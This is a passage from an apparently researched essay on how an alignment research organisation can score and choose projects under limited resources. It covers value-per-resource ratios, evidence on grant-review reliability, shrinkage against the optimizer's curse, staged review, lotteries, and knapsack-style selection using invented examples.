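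Pannell's system scores environmental assets by comparing them with a table of well-known assets that have suggested scores. Each point represents $20 million. An alignment organisation could make a similar table of finished research results, which should vary widely in value, perhaps from 1 unit to 1,000. Pannell warns that groups may set values too high, and recommends comparing their assumptions across projects.

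Some cost-effectiveness models of AI safety training programmes use another unit, the *quality-adjusted research year*. One unit is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist at peak productivity. The scientist has average ability for the machine-learning field and works on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

Modellers multiply the time a researcher spends on a topic by an ability weight and a relevance weight. The ability weight is the number of hours of an average researcher's work that they would trade for one hour of this researcher's. The relevance weight is the equivalent ratio for topics. If a scientist with an ability weight of 2 spends half a year on a topic with a relevance weight of 10, the work counts as 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 quality-adjusted research years. The models also reduce the total for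 later work and for the chance that a researcher leaves the field. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

This unit suits courses and conferences, which are meant to produce more or better-directed research time. Organisers can also check parts of it, such as how many participants became researchers. But it measures labour, so two projects with equally able teams, the same topic and the same length get the same score, even if one settles an important decision and the other never could. A project that takes two years to find an answer scores higher than one that finds it in six months. An organisation that counted its agents' working days as research time could raise its scores just by running more agents. The relevance weight comes closest to measuring value, but it applies to a whole topic, so it can't separate projects within that topic.

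Experts can also compare results two at a time. They should assume that both projects succeed and that people act on both results, because the formula already includes those chances. Suppose the experts judge that result X is worth three times as much as Y, Y four times as much as Z, and X six times as much as Z. These answers conflict, since the first two imply that X is worth twelve times as much as Z. One way to reconcile them is to score each result by the geometric mean of its ratios to all three results, counting its ratio to itself as 1. If the scores are scaled so that Z is worth 10 units, Y is worth about 32 and X about 76.

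The experts need to give ratios, because choosing the better result in each pair gives only a ranking. A statistical model can turn the share of experts who prefer each result into scores, but those scores mostly measure agreement. Ten experts may all prefer a result that is worth only 5% more. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of senior researchers' time, since 30 proposals make 435 pairs. Comparing each proposal with a few reference results is quicker.

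Direct comparison covers the results themselves, which quality-adjusted research years leave out, but it is harder to check afterwards. An organisation can count how many people a course brought into research, but it has no easy way to observe whether one result was worth three times as much as another.

### What funders score

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round. The institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Applications are closed, and the institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

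The Alignment Project's reviewers assessed whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether its team and requested resources were likely to deliver, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Successful applications had to pass all five criteria, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The amount requested did not affect an applicant's chances as long as the applicant fully justified it.

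The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published criteria closer to the value formula in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026. Its reviewers would mainly consider how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could affect "high-stakes decision-making" if it did. These criteria were for forecasting and reasoning projects, so they do not show how the funder scores alignment research.

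| Part of the ratio score | Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving's forecasting call |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | Relevance | Impact on important decisions |
| Chance of success | Feasibility, team and resources | Likelihood of success |
| Chance of use | Actionability | Partly covered by impact |
| World without the project | Partly covered by innovation | Not a main criterion |
| Delay | No preference between immediate and longer-term effects | Not a main criterion |
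| Scarce resource | Budget must be reasonable | Not a main criterion |

Neither set of criteria includes dividing value by a resource, although some funders in the Alignment Project's coalition could add their own scoring. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so one of the largest cost as much as twenty of the smallest. Ignoring that difference could lose a lot of value if money was the scarce resource, but it gives applicants less reason to understate what they need.

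Requiring a pass on every criterion, like multiplying scores, rules out a proposal that nobody could act on. But it does not distinguish a proposal that barely passes from one that would do ten times as much good. ARIA, a British government research agency, instead expects proposals to "spike against criteria", which suggests that it looks for outstanding strengths.

A funder's scarcest resource may be staff time rather than money. Coefficient Giving said in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, that it expects its giving in that field to keep growing. But it moved staff time away from the call and towards looking for important gaps itself. A funder in that position has more reason to divide a proposal's value by staff hours than by dollars.

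### Results that also speed up capabilities

Some alignment results help developers build more capable AI. A method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably, for instance, may make them safer but also more useful for dangerous work. If the organisation thinks faster progress in capabilities is harmful, the value score should include that harm.

Under Pannell's rule, costs that use up the limited pool go in the denominator, and other costs come off the benefit. In his example, a project has benefits of $10 million, uses $2 million from the limited budget and costs others $1 million, so its ratio is (10 − 1) ÷ 2 = 4.5. A speed-up in capabilities uses no reviewer hours, so by the same logic its expected harm would come off the value score.

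The harm needs its own probability, because developers might use a result to improve capabilities even if nobody uses it for safety. Suppose the large study has a 10% chance of revealing a training technique that causes harm worth 300 units in present value. Subtracting the expected harm of 30 units lowers the study's value score to 60 and its ratio score to 1. If another group would publish the technique two months later, only the harm from those two months counts. The organisation could also keep the technique private, but that might prevent others from using the safety result, so it should score the two publication plans separately.

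Even if people disagree widely about the harm, they can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. In this example, the study's value score is positive as long as the expected harm is below 90 units. The organisation should reject any project with a negative score before dividing scores by reviewer hours. Otherwise a project that scores −30 would look better if it used 60 hours than if it used 5, because −0.5 is higher than −6.

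### Can anyone put a number on alignment?

Much alignment research aims to prevent disasters that have never happened, so no track record shows how much harm a project is likely to avert. Some critics would say that any estimate is too uncertain to use. Others might say that a better understanding of AI and a lower risk of catastrophe can't be measured on the same scale.

In reply to a similar worry about environmental projects, Pannell points out that programmes without explicit priorities still set them "implicitly". In the invented example, an organisation could spend 60 reviewer hours on the study or on twelve audits of 5 hours each. If it knows about both options and chooses the study to get the most value, it judges the study to be worth more than all twelve audits. Writing the values down lets others question that judgement. A senior official told Pannell she opposed including values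 because they might cause controversy, but he argues that leaving them out tends to direct money to less valuable projects.

This reply is a stronger answer to the idea that an organisation can avoid comparing values than to doubts about the numbers. A choice shows only which option the organisation preferred, and a series of choices may be inconsistent. An executive at Hoechst complained that the company's scoring model gave a false impression of precision, and an organisation that writes down an estimate of 90 without a range can give the same impression.

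Many decisions do not need a precise number, though. The audits have a ratio score of 8, so the study would need a value score above 480 to be a better use of 60 hours than twelve audits. A director who values the study at 50 and one who values it at 200 should both choose the audits.

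## Correcting for unreliable scores

A value score is a forecast, and forecasts about research are often wrong. An organisation can still use the scores if it knows roughly how wrong they tend to be. Most of the evidence on how accurate such forecasts are comes from public grant review, where records go back decades, and some comes from AI research.

### What grant reviewers can predict

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score biomedical grant applications, and the agency turns the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis that compared these percentiles with later results for more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications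 and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held among applicants with similar track records, so reviewers evidently learn something from a proposal that the applicant's CV does not show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have funded 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

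Both results can be true. The average grant in the full data received 291 citations, so a 15% drop is about 43 citations, but the standard deviation across grants was 574. A difference of 43 is easy to see in averages across a hundred thousand grants but almost useless for choosing between two of them. Fang and colleagues also excluded the weaker grants, which are the easiest to tell apart from the rest. Neither analysis covers rejected applications, and citations are a poor measure of what a result is worth.

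Reviewers also disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about the applications' quality (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

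However, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications. They measure *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Suppose reviewers' errors and the proposals' true quality both have a standard deviation of 4 points. Reliability is then 16 ÷ (16 + 16) = 0.5. Among the best proposals, true quality might have a standard deviation of only 1, and reliability would then fall to 1 ÷ (1 + 16), or about 0.06, even though the reviewers are just as careful. When Erosheva and colleagues used scores from the full range of applications at the NIH and another American reviewing body, reliability was above 0.6.

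So reviewers can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can barely rank the strong ones. This is a problem for an organisation with more good proposals than it can carry out, since most of its hard choices are among the strong ones.

Adding reviewers raises reliability slowly. If one reviewer's reliability is *ρ*, the average of *n* independent reviewers has a reliability of *nρ* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.3, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.56, and it takes seven reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) calculate that funders with typical levels of agreement would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application. They also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and traced only 3.1% of the disagreement to stable habits of individual reviewers,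 so replacing or retraining a few reviewers would do little to reduce it. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more, but only modestly.

Discussion can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that individual reviewers began with an agreement score of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Reviewers on each panel had converged on a view that other panels did not share. An organisation should collect written scores before anyone discusses a proposal, or it will not know how much its estimators disagree.

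### Predicting AI experiments

AI research offers a cleaner test, because many of its methods are tested on the same benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on more benchmarks. They gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 experts in language processing, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Even the best expert on each topic, whom the team identified in hindsight, was right only 60% of the time.

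Wen and colleagues then trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' pairs right, and 77% of a full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the training, it did no better than chance, and neither did other leading models of the time. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the trained system got 21 right (63.6%). With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%.

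*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training match or beat frontier models at forecasting which method will win on a benchmark. Its researchers have not yet tested whether a team that uses these forecasts to shortlist ideas produces better research. The forecasts also inform only one factor in the value score, the chance of success.

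*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared scores for ideas with scores for the finished work. Each of 43 researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Human experts had proposed 19 of the ideas and a language model the other 24. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished papers out of ten.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
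|---|---|---|
| Average overall score before the work | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Average overall score after the work | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Correlation between the two scores | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had raised earlier.

The correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. All the ideas also concerned ways of prompting language models. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance too, but scores clearly fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, by about 1.3 points. An organisation whose agents write proposals should keep separate records for them, because a correction that suits human proposals would leave the agents'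 proposals overrated.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high. Suppose ten proposals are each truly worth 10 units, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 22, so an organisation that funds the top proposal will expect about 22 units and get 10. With thirty proposals, the highest estimate averages about 26, so the disappointment grows with the length of the list. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

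The remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and moves unreliable estimates furthest:

Corrected score = *m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), where *w* = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *e*²)

Here *x* is the estimate, *m* is the average true value of comparable projects, *t* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The formula is exact when true values and errors both follow bell curves.

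In another invented example, an organisation is choosing between a speculative project and a replication of an earlier result. The true values of comparable projects average 10, with a standard deviation of 4.

| | Speculative project | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate (*x*) | 25 | 18 |
| Error (*e*) | 8 | 2 |
| Weight (*w*) | 16 ÷ 80 = 0.2 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 |
| Corrected score | 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 13 | 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 16.4 |

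The correction reverses the order, putting the replication ahead of the speculative project. The estimate of 25 is weak evidence of the speculative project's value because an error of 8 could easily have produced it. The speculative project still has about a one-in-five chance of being the better of the two.

If every estimate has the same error, shrinkage doesn't change the order of the value scores, but it can change the order of the ratio scores. Suppose one project has an estimate of 25 and needs 10 reviewer hours, and another has an estimate of 12 and needs 5. Their ratio scores are 2.5 and 2.4. If both estimates have an error of 8, the corrected values are 13 and 10.4, and the ratio scores become 1.3 and 2.1.

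An organisation can work out *t* and *e* from its own records. If two people estimate each project independently, half the average squared difference between their estimates gives *e*² for a single estimator. This misses any error that both people share, such as enthusiasm for a fashionable topic, so past forecasts checked against results are a better source. The variance of the raw estimates is *t*² + *e*², so if past estimates have a standard deviation of 5 and an error with a standard deviation of 3, the true values have a standard deviation of 4. The weight *w* equals the reliability, so an organisation that relies on a single reviewer with a reliability of 0.3 should keep 30% of any difference from the average.

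One objection is that this penalises the unusual projects that might matter most, since an average of past work is a poor guide to a new kind of project. Using a suitable scale partly answers this. If finished results vary in value from 1 unit to 1,000, errors are better expressed as factors than as amounts, and the formula should be applied to the logarithms of the scores. Suppose that a typical project is worth 10 and that one standard deviation is a factor of 4. Someone estimates a new project at 1,000, with an error of a factor of 10. The corrected middle estimate is about 34, and the average, which the value score needs, is about 69 because of the small chance of a very large result. This is a severe cut, but the project is still well ahead of a typical one. If the organisation has evidence that a class of projects is more valuable or more varied than the rest, it should give that class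 its own *m* and *t*, but it should not count the proposer's confidence as such evidence.

### Why small denominators make it worse

Errors in the hours estimate distort the ratio score most when the estimate is small. If the invented large study and short audit each take ten hours longer than planned, the study's score falls from 1.5 to 1.3, while the audit's falls from 8 to 2.7. The audit still ranks higher, but it would not have if its original lead had been small enough.

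Errors in the denominator also fail to cancel out. Suppose a project worth 20 units needs 5 hours, and an estimator is equally likely to say 2 or 8. The hours estimate is right on average, but the ratio score is either 10 or 2.5, which averages 6.25, when the true ratio is 4. Sorting by ratio score then fills the top of the list with projects whose hours estimates are too low. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it affects quick, vaguely planned projects most.

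Setting a minimum number of reviewer hours limits the effect of underestimates. If no project has ever taken less than four reviewer hours, including questions, delays and a final check, the organisation should enter at least four hours for every project, even if the proposal estimates fewer. Some tasks really do take half an hour, and the organisation can group several of them into one item. Where hours are uncertain, it should divide the average value by the average hours rather than average the ratios from each scenario.

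Ranges show which differences in score are worth debating. A project worth between 15 and 25 units that needs between 4 and 10 hours has a ratio score between 1.5 and 6.25, so there is little point in debating whether it belongs above or below a project with a similar range. The organisation can instead sort projects into three tiers: those it would fund under almost any reasonable estimates, those it would reject under almost any, and those in between. When researchers allowed for chance differences between panel members' scores in an Australian medical funding round, 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did and 29% sometimes did. If those shares are typical, exact ranks matter for fewer than a third of proposals.

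### How much assessment is worth its cost

Suppose the organisation with 400 reviewer hours in a quarter receives 100 proposals. If reviewers spend three hours on each, they have 100 hours left for research. They could instead assess the proposals in stages.

| Stage | Proposals | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Short assessment | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Full assessment | 15 | 3 | 45 |
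| Total | | | 110 |

That leaves 290 hours for projects, nearly three times as many. The NIH does something similar. A few reviewers give each application a preliminary score, and the panel never discusses the bottom 40% to 50%.

A quick read is unreliable, so reviewers should use it to reject a proposal only when even an optimistic estimate falls short. Suppose the last project to get hours has a ratio score of 1.5. If a new proposal needs 20 hours and could be worth at most 25 units, its ratio score can't exceed 1.25, so reviewers can reject it without another look. If it could be worth 60, it should go on to the next stage, even though 60 is unlikely.

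Language models could do some of the early reading. Researchers usually test such tools by checking whether they agree with human reviewers, but *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that low agreement among the reviewers themselves limits how closely any other scorer can match them. A tool that disagreed with reviewers could be better or worse than they are. Comparing its forecasts with the results of finished projects would show which.

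Another hour of assessment is worthwhile if the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the gain from the change, exceeds what the hour would produce elsewhere. For example, if an hour has a 10% chance of changing a decision and the change would add 30 units, the hour is worth 3 units. This is a good use of a reviewer's time if the cutoff is 1.5 units per hour.

Many assessments fail this test. Suppose that the speculative project and the replication need the same number of hours, and the organisation has room for only one. The replication has the higher corrected score, 16.4 against 13. Learning the speculative project's exact value would usually leave the choice unchanged, and would add only 0.33 units on average. At 1.5 units per hour, that would justify at most 13 minutes of a reviewer's time. If the two projects had tied at 16.4, it would justify up to 57 minutes. With every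 value and error ten times as large, a tie would justify more than nine hours. Reviewers should therefore focus careful assessment on large, uncertain projects near the cutoff. A short pilot may settle the question when reading the proposal can't.

Some institutions receive more proposals than a panel can read properly. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, receives about 1,700 a year. In 2021 it moved most of them from panels to *distributed peer review*, in which applicants review one another's proposals. For each proposal a team submits, one of its members ranks ten from other teams, so reviewing capacity grows with the number of proposals. The European Southern Observatory uses a similar system for proposals that request less telescope time.

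Distributed review moves the work to people whose time may be less scarce, though the total stays the same. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a review took 52.5 minutes on average. At that rate, five reviews of each of 40 proposals would take 175 hours, or 44% of the invented organisation's senior time for the quarter. If the teams reviewed one another, each would spend about four and a half hours. This helps only if junior researchers do the reviewing and have hours to spare. Requiring a human on the team to do five reviews for each proposal it submits also discourages teams from having agents write dozens of them.

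Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their rivals. An organisation can split the proposals into two groups, give each group its own share of the reviewer hours, and have the applicants in each group review the other group's proposals. Junior reviewers may also be worse at judging what a result would change, so senior staff could make that part of the estimate themselves at the final stage.

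### Lotteries near the cutoff

If reviewers can't tell the proposals near the cutoff apart, the organisation could draw lots among them. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers should only identify the top 20% of applications, and that the agency could then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. *Research Funding*, an essay in favour of a modified lottery, argues that the NIH's main way of allocating money is inadequate for prioritising applications.

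Fang and colleagues estimate that choosing 50 out of 100 good grants by score would pick about 29 of the 50 more productive ones, while a lottery would pick 25. If the scores already exist, those four extra successes are worth having, because the reviewers have already spent their time and ignoring the scores would save none of it. A lottery makes sense when the organisation decides on it beforehand and skips the scoring.

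A lottery should also cover only projects that really are close. Drawing lots between the replication and the speculative project would lose 1.7 units on average compared with choosing the replication. After the short assessment, the organisation can fund the clear winners, reject the clear losers, and go through the rest in random order, funding each one that fits in the remaining hours. It should announce this rule in advance so that disappointed teams don't suspect someone of repeating the draw to change the result.

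*Funding decision making systems* describes another way to avoid a sharp cutoff, which is to give each proposal a share of its requested money based on its rating. This suits work that a team can scale down, but not projects that yield little until they are complete.

### Comparing forecasts with results

All these corrections depend on how accurate the organisation's own estimates are, and published studies of medical grants are a weak guide to that. Before each project starts, estimators should record its value score, chance of success and expected hours, with a range for each. When the project ends, people who have not seen the forecast should score the result against the same table of reference results the estimators used, because they may score a project more generously if they know it was a favourite.

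Estimates of a project's chance of success take a long time to check. If estimators give each of 20 projects a 30% chance, the organisation should expect 6 successes, but anything from 2 to 10 would be unsurprising. It can learn faster by also recording forecasts that can be checked within weeks, such as whether a training run will finish on time or whether a method will beat its baseline. Someone who is overconfident in these forecasts is probably also overconfident about projects' chances of success.

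An organisation that only sees the results of projects it funded can't tell whether it is rejecting good ones. To find out, it needs to fund a few near-misses chosen at random. In the larger analysis of NIH grants, about 1% had scores worse than 50, and these earned more citations than the results of better-scored grants would predict. But officials had picked them by hand, presumably for their promise, so their success is weak evidence of how the typical rejected application would have done.

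The experiment gives up little value because near-misses score just below the cutoff. If the organisation sets aside 15 of 300 reviewer hours for projects with a ratio score of 1.2, when the cutoff is 1.5, it loses about 4.5 units of value. The funded projects are together worth at least 450 units, so the loss is at most 1%. But 15 hours will cover only two or three small projects a quarter, so it may take years to gather enough of them to compare with the projects just above the cutoff.

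The organisation can also use its records to estimate how much shrinkage to apply. If it plots the value of each finished project against its original estimate and draws the best-fitting straight line, the slope is an estimate of *w*. A slope of 0.8 means that a project scored 10 units above the average turns out to be about 8 above it. A slope of 0.2 means that the project turns out to be only 2 above, and that the assessments the organisation has been paying for are of little use in predicting value.

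## Choosing projects when one resource is limited

An organisation that has a corrected value score and a resource estimate for each proposal can rank the proposals by value per unit of the resource. Funding them in that order is the best policy when projects are divisible, but a team that gets half the processors it needs for a training run may produce no result. The organisation has to fund such projects in full or not at all.

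### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this the *knapsack problem*: choosing whole items of known value and size to get the most value within a size limit. Suppose there are *n* proposals. Project *i* has a value score of *v*ᵢ and needs *g*ᵢ units of the binding resource, of which the organisation has *G* units. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the organisation funds project *i* and 0 if it does not. The problem is then to

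maximise *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*x*ₙ

subject to *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *G*.

Adding the values together assumes that no project's value depends on which others the organisation funds.

In an invented example, an alignment organisation has six proposals for the coming quarter.

| Project | Value score | Thousand GPU-hours | Reviewer hours | Value per thousand GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
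| A. Large training study | 90 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |
| B. Interpretability study | 40 | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| C. Theory paper | 30 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| D. Automated sweep | 52 | 40 | 5 | 1.3 |
| E. Test dataset | 36 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| F. Replications | 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| All six | 268 | 128 | 147 | |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In the automated sweep, agents try many versions of a training method and a program scores each one, so people have little to check.

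The organisation has 84 thousand GPU-hours and 150 reviewer hours. It has enough reviewer hours to review all six projects, with three left over, but it is 44 thousand GPU-hours short of what they need. GPU-hours are therefore the binding constraint, and the projects should be ranked by value per GPU-hour.

### The greedy rule

The *greedy rule* is the usual quick way to choose a set:

1. Remove any project that has a negative value score or needs more than the whole budget.
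2. Divide each remaining project's value score by the amount of the binding resource it needs.
3. Sort the projects from the highest ratio score to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, funding each project that fits in what is left and skipping each one that does not.

Here the organisation funds C, B, E and F first. They use 28 thousand GPU-hours, leaving 56 thousand, and yield 126 units of value. Project A is next but needs 60 thousand, so the organisation skips it and funds D, which needs 40 thousand. The total value is 178 units, and 16 thousand GPU-hours go unused.

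If A were divisible, the organisation could give it the remaining 56 thousand GPU-hours and get 84 of its 90 units, for a total of 210. Dantzig (1957), in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems*, showed that the highest possible total for divisible items comes, as here, from funding them in descending order of ratio until one no longer fits, then giving that one whatever is left. The proof in *0-1 Knapsack problem*, a chapter of a 1990 textbook by Martello and Toth, uses the same exchange argument as the first invented example, where reviewer hours were moved from the study to the audit.

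Although A cannot be split, no set of whole projects can be worth more than 210, because allowing an organisation to split projects only adds options and so cannot lower its best total. The greedy set's 178 is therefore at least 84% of the best total possible with whole projects.

With six projects, the best set is easy to find by hand. If the organisation leaves A out, the other five all fit and are worth 178. If it funds A, 24 thousand GPU-hours remain, which is too few for D. The other four need 28 thousand, so at least one of them has to go. Dropping C frees only one thousand, which is not enough, and F is worth the least of the other three. The best set is therefore A, B, C and E, which uses 78 thousand GPU-hours and is worth 196. The greedy rule lost 18 units, or about 9%, because A narrowly failed to fit.

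Ranking the six by value alone would also have selected A, B, C and E, but only by luck. If the organisation had only 60 thousand GPU-hours, ranking by value would give all of them to A, for a total value of 90. The greedy rule would fund C, B, E and F, for a value of 126, and the best set would be B, C, D and E, with a value of 158.

### How bad the greedy rule can be

The greedy rule can lose far more than 9%. Suppose the organisation has 84 thousand GPU-hours and two proposals. A quick check is worth 2 units of value and needs one thousand GPU-hours, while a study is worth 84 units and needs all 84 thousand. The check has the higher ratio score, so the organisation funds it first. That leaves too few GPU-hours for the study, so the organisation gets 2 units instead of 84.

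It can avoid such failures by comparing the greedy set with the most valuable single project and funding whichever is worth more. The result is always worth at least half as much as the best set. To see why, take the first project on the sorted list that does not fit, which Martello and Toth call the critical item. The divisible solution contains every project before the critical one and only part of the critical one, so the best set cannot be worth more than the earlier projects plus the whole critical project. The greedy set is worth at least as much as the earlier projects, and the most valuable single project is worth at least as much as the critical one. The larger of these two values is at least half their sum, and therefore at least half the value of the best set.

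In the six-project example, the earlier projects are worth 126 and the critical project, A, is worth 90. Their sum is 216, so the better of the two options must be worth at least half that, or 108. The greedy set is worth 178, well above this minimum.

No stronger guarantee is possible for this method. Suppose the budget can cover two projects that each need 42 thousand GPU-hours and are each worth 42 units. A third project needs one thousand GPU-hours and is worth 1.1 units. The method selects the small project first because its value per GPU-hour is slightly higher, which leaves room for only one of the others. The total value is 43.1 units, just over half of the 84 that the two larger projects would have yielded together.

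For most organisations a different limit is more informative. The same argument shows that the best set is worth at most the value of the greedy set plus the value of the critical project. If the greedy set is worth 1,000 units and the critical project is worth 20, the best set is worth at most 1,020. An organisation choosing among hundreds of small projects can therefore use the greedy rule alone, but one considering a training run as large as the rest of its programme should also compare other sets of projects.

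### What one more GPU-hour is worth

The *shadow price* of a resource is the extra value that one more unit would add under the best allocation. In the divisible version of the example, another thousand GPU-hours would go to A and yield 1.5 units of value, so the shadow price is 1.5 per thousand GPU-hours. It stays at 1.5 for any budget between 28 thousand GPU-hours, where A begins to receive some, and 88 thousand, where A has all it needs. Beyond that, extra hours would go to D, and the shadow price would drop to 1.3. Above 128 thousand it would be zero, because the organisation could fund everything. The shadow price of reviewer hours is already zero.

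The organisation can use the shadow price to sort proposals quickly, by subtracting 1.5 units from each project's value score for every thousand GPU-hours it needs.

| Project | Value score | Charge at 1.5 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| C | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| E | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| F | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| A | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| D | 52 | 60 | −8 |

Ranking projects by value minus weighted resource use usually goes wrong because nobody knows the right weight. The right weight is the shadow price, which the organisation must find by working through the list once. It can then use that price to assess proposals that arrive late. At a shadow price of 1.5 units per thousand GPU-hours, a new project worth 12 units that needs 10 thousand GPU-hours would use 15 units' worth of computing, so it is probably not worth funding.

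The remainders also show which decisions can be settled without debate. Leaving out B would lower the upper limit of 210 by at least 32.5, to 177.5. The greedy set is already worth 178, so any better set must include B. By the same calculation, leaving out F lowers the limit only to 205, so a better set without F is possible, and the best set does leave out F.

When projects must be funded whole, the shadow price is only a guide. Renting up to three thousand more GPU-hours would gain the organisation nothing, because no better set would fit. Renting four thousand would make room for both A and F and raise the total from 196 to 216. That is a gain of 5 units per thousand GPU-hours, more than three times the shadow price. The shadow price can also be too high. The best set leaves six thousand GPU-hours unused, so a project that needed five thousand would be worth funding even if it yielded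 only 3 units. Before buying capacity or turning down a small project, the organisation should recalculate the best set with the change included.

It should also ask A's team whether it could run the study with 56 thousand GPU-hours. If the study's value fell in proportion, it would still be worth 84. The smaller study would fit alongside B, C, E and F, bringing the total to the full 210. A small cut to one large project can add more value than a better method of choosing among fixed projects, as long as the reduced project can still answer its research question.

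### When to look for the exact answer

Six projects have only 64 possible combinations, but thirty have over a billion. A computer does not have to try them all. *Comment on Dantzig's Paper on Discrete Variable Extremum Problems* (Bellman, 1957) points out that Dantzig's paper included an exact method based on dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller problems.

The program takes the projects one at a time. For every possible budget, it records the best total from the projects considered so far. When it reaches project *m*, it updates each entry:

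*f*ₘ(*c*) = the larger of *f*ₘ₋₁(*c*) and *f*ₘ₋₁(*c* − *g*ₘ) + *v*ₘ

Here *f*ₘ(*c*) is the best total from the first *m* projects with a budget of *c*. The first option leaves project *m* out, and the second includes it and makes the best use of what remains. If the project needs more than *c*, only the first option is available.

Suppose F is the last proposal considered. Without F, the best total value from 84 thousand GPU-hours is 196. Including F leaves 74 thousand for the others, which can yield at most 160, from A, B and C. Adding F's 20 gives 180, which is less than 196, so F is left out. For 300 proposals and a budget of 84 thousand GPU-hours, counted in whole thousands, the table has about 25,000 entries, which any laptop can fill almost instantly.

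Computing time is therefore no reason to settle for the greedy rule. It is less clear whether the estimates justify the extra precision. According to Cooper and colleagues, dozens of articles on selecting research projects had appeared by the early 1970s, and most proposed mathematical optimisation. But few of the articles described any attempt to use the methods in a company.

The greedy and exact sets both contain B, C and E. The exact set adds A, worth 90, while the greedy set adds D and F, worth 72 together. The exact set's advantage disappears if A's value score is 25% too high, and A is probably the hardest of the six to value because it is a large one-off study with few past projects to compare it with. The exact set also no longer fits if A needs over 10% more GPU-hours than estimated.

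An organisation should start by comparing the value of the greedy set with the divisible limit. If they are within a few per cent of each other, the difference is smaller than the errors in the scores, and the organisation can fund the greedy set. If the gap is wide, as it is here, it should find the exact set and review further the projects that appear in only one of the two sets. Here, reviewers need to settle whether A is worth more than 72, but they don't need to review B, C and E again.

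The exact set also needs some explanation. F's team will see that A was funded with a ratio score of 1.5 while their own project, with a score of 2, was not. F was left out because it does not fit alongside A and the three smaller projects, and dropping F loses less value than dropping anything else that would make room. Teams may accept this more readily if the organisation publishes the calculation with the decision.

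### How companies use the ratio

English China Clay, which was short of capital, ranked its projects by expected commercial value divided by capital cost. Cooper and colleagues tested the same rule in simulations on random sets of projects and found that it worked very well, though they gave no figures.

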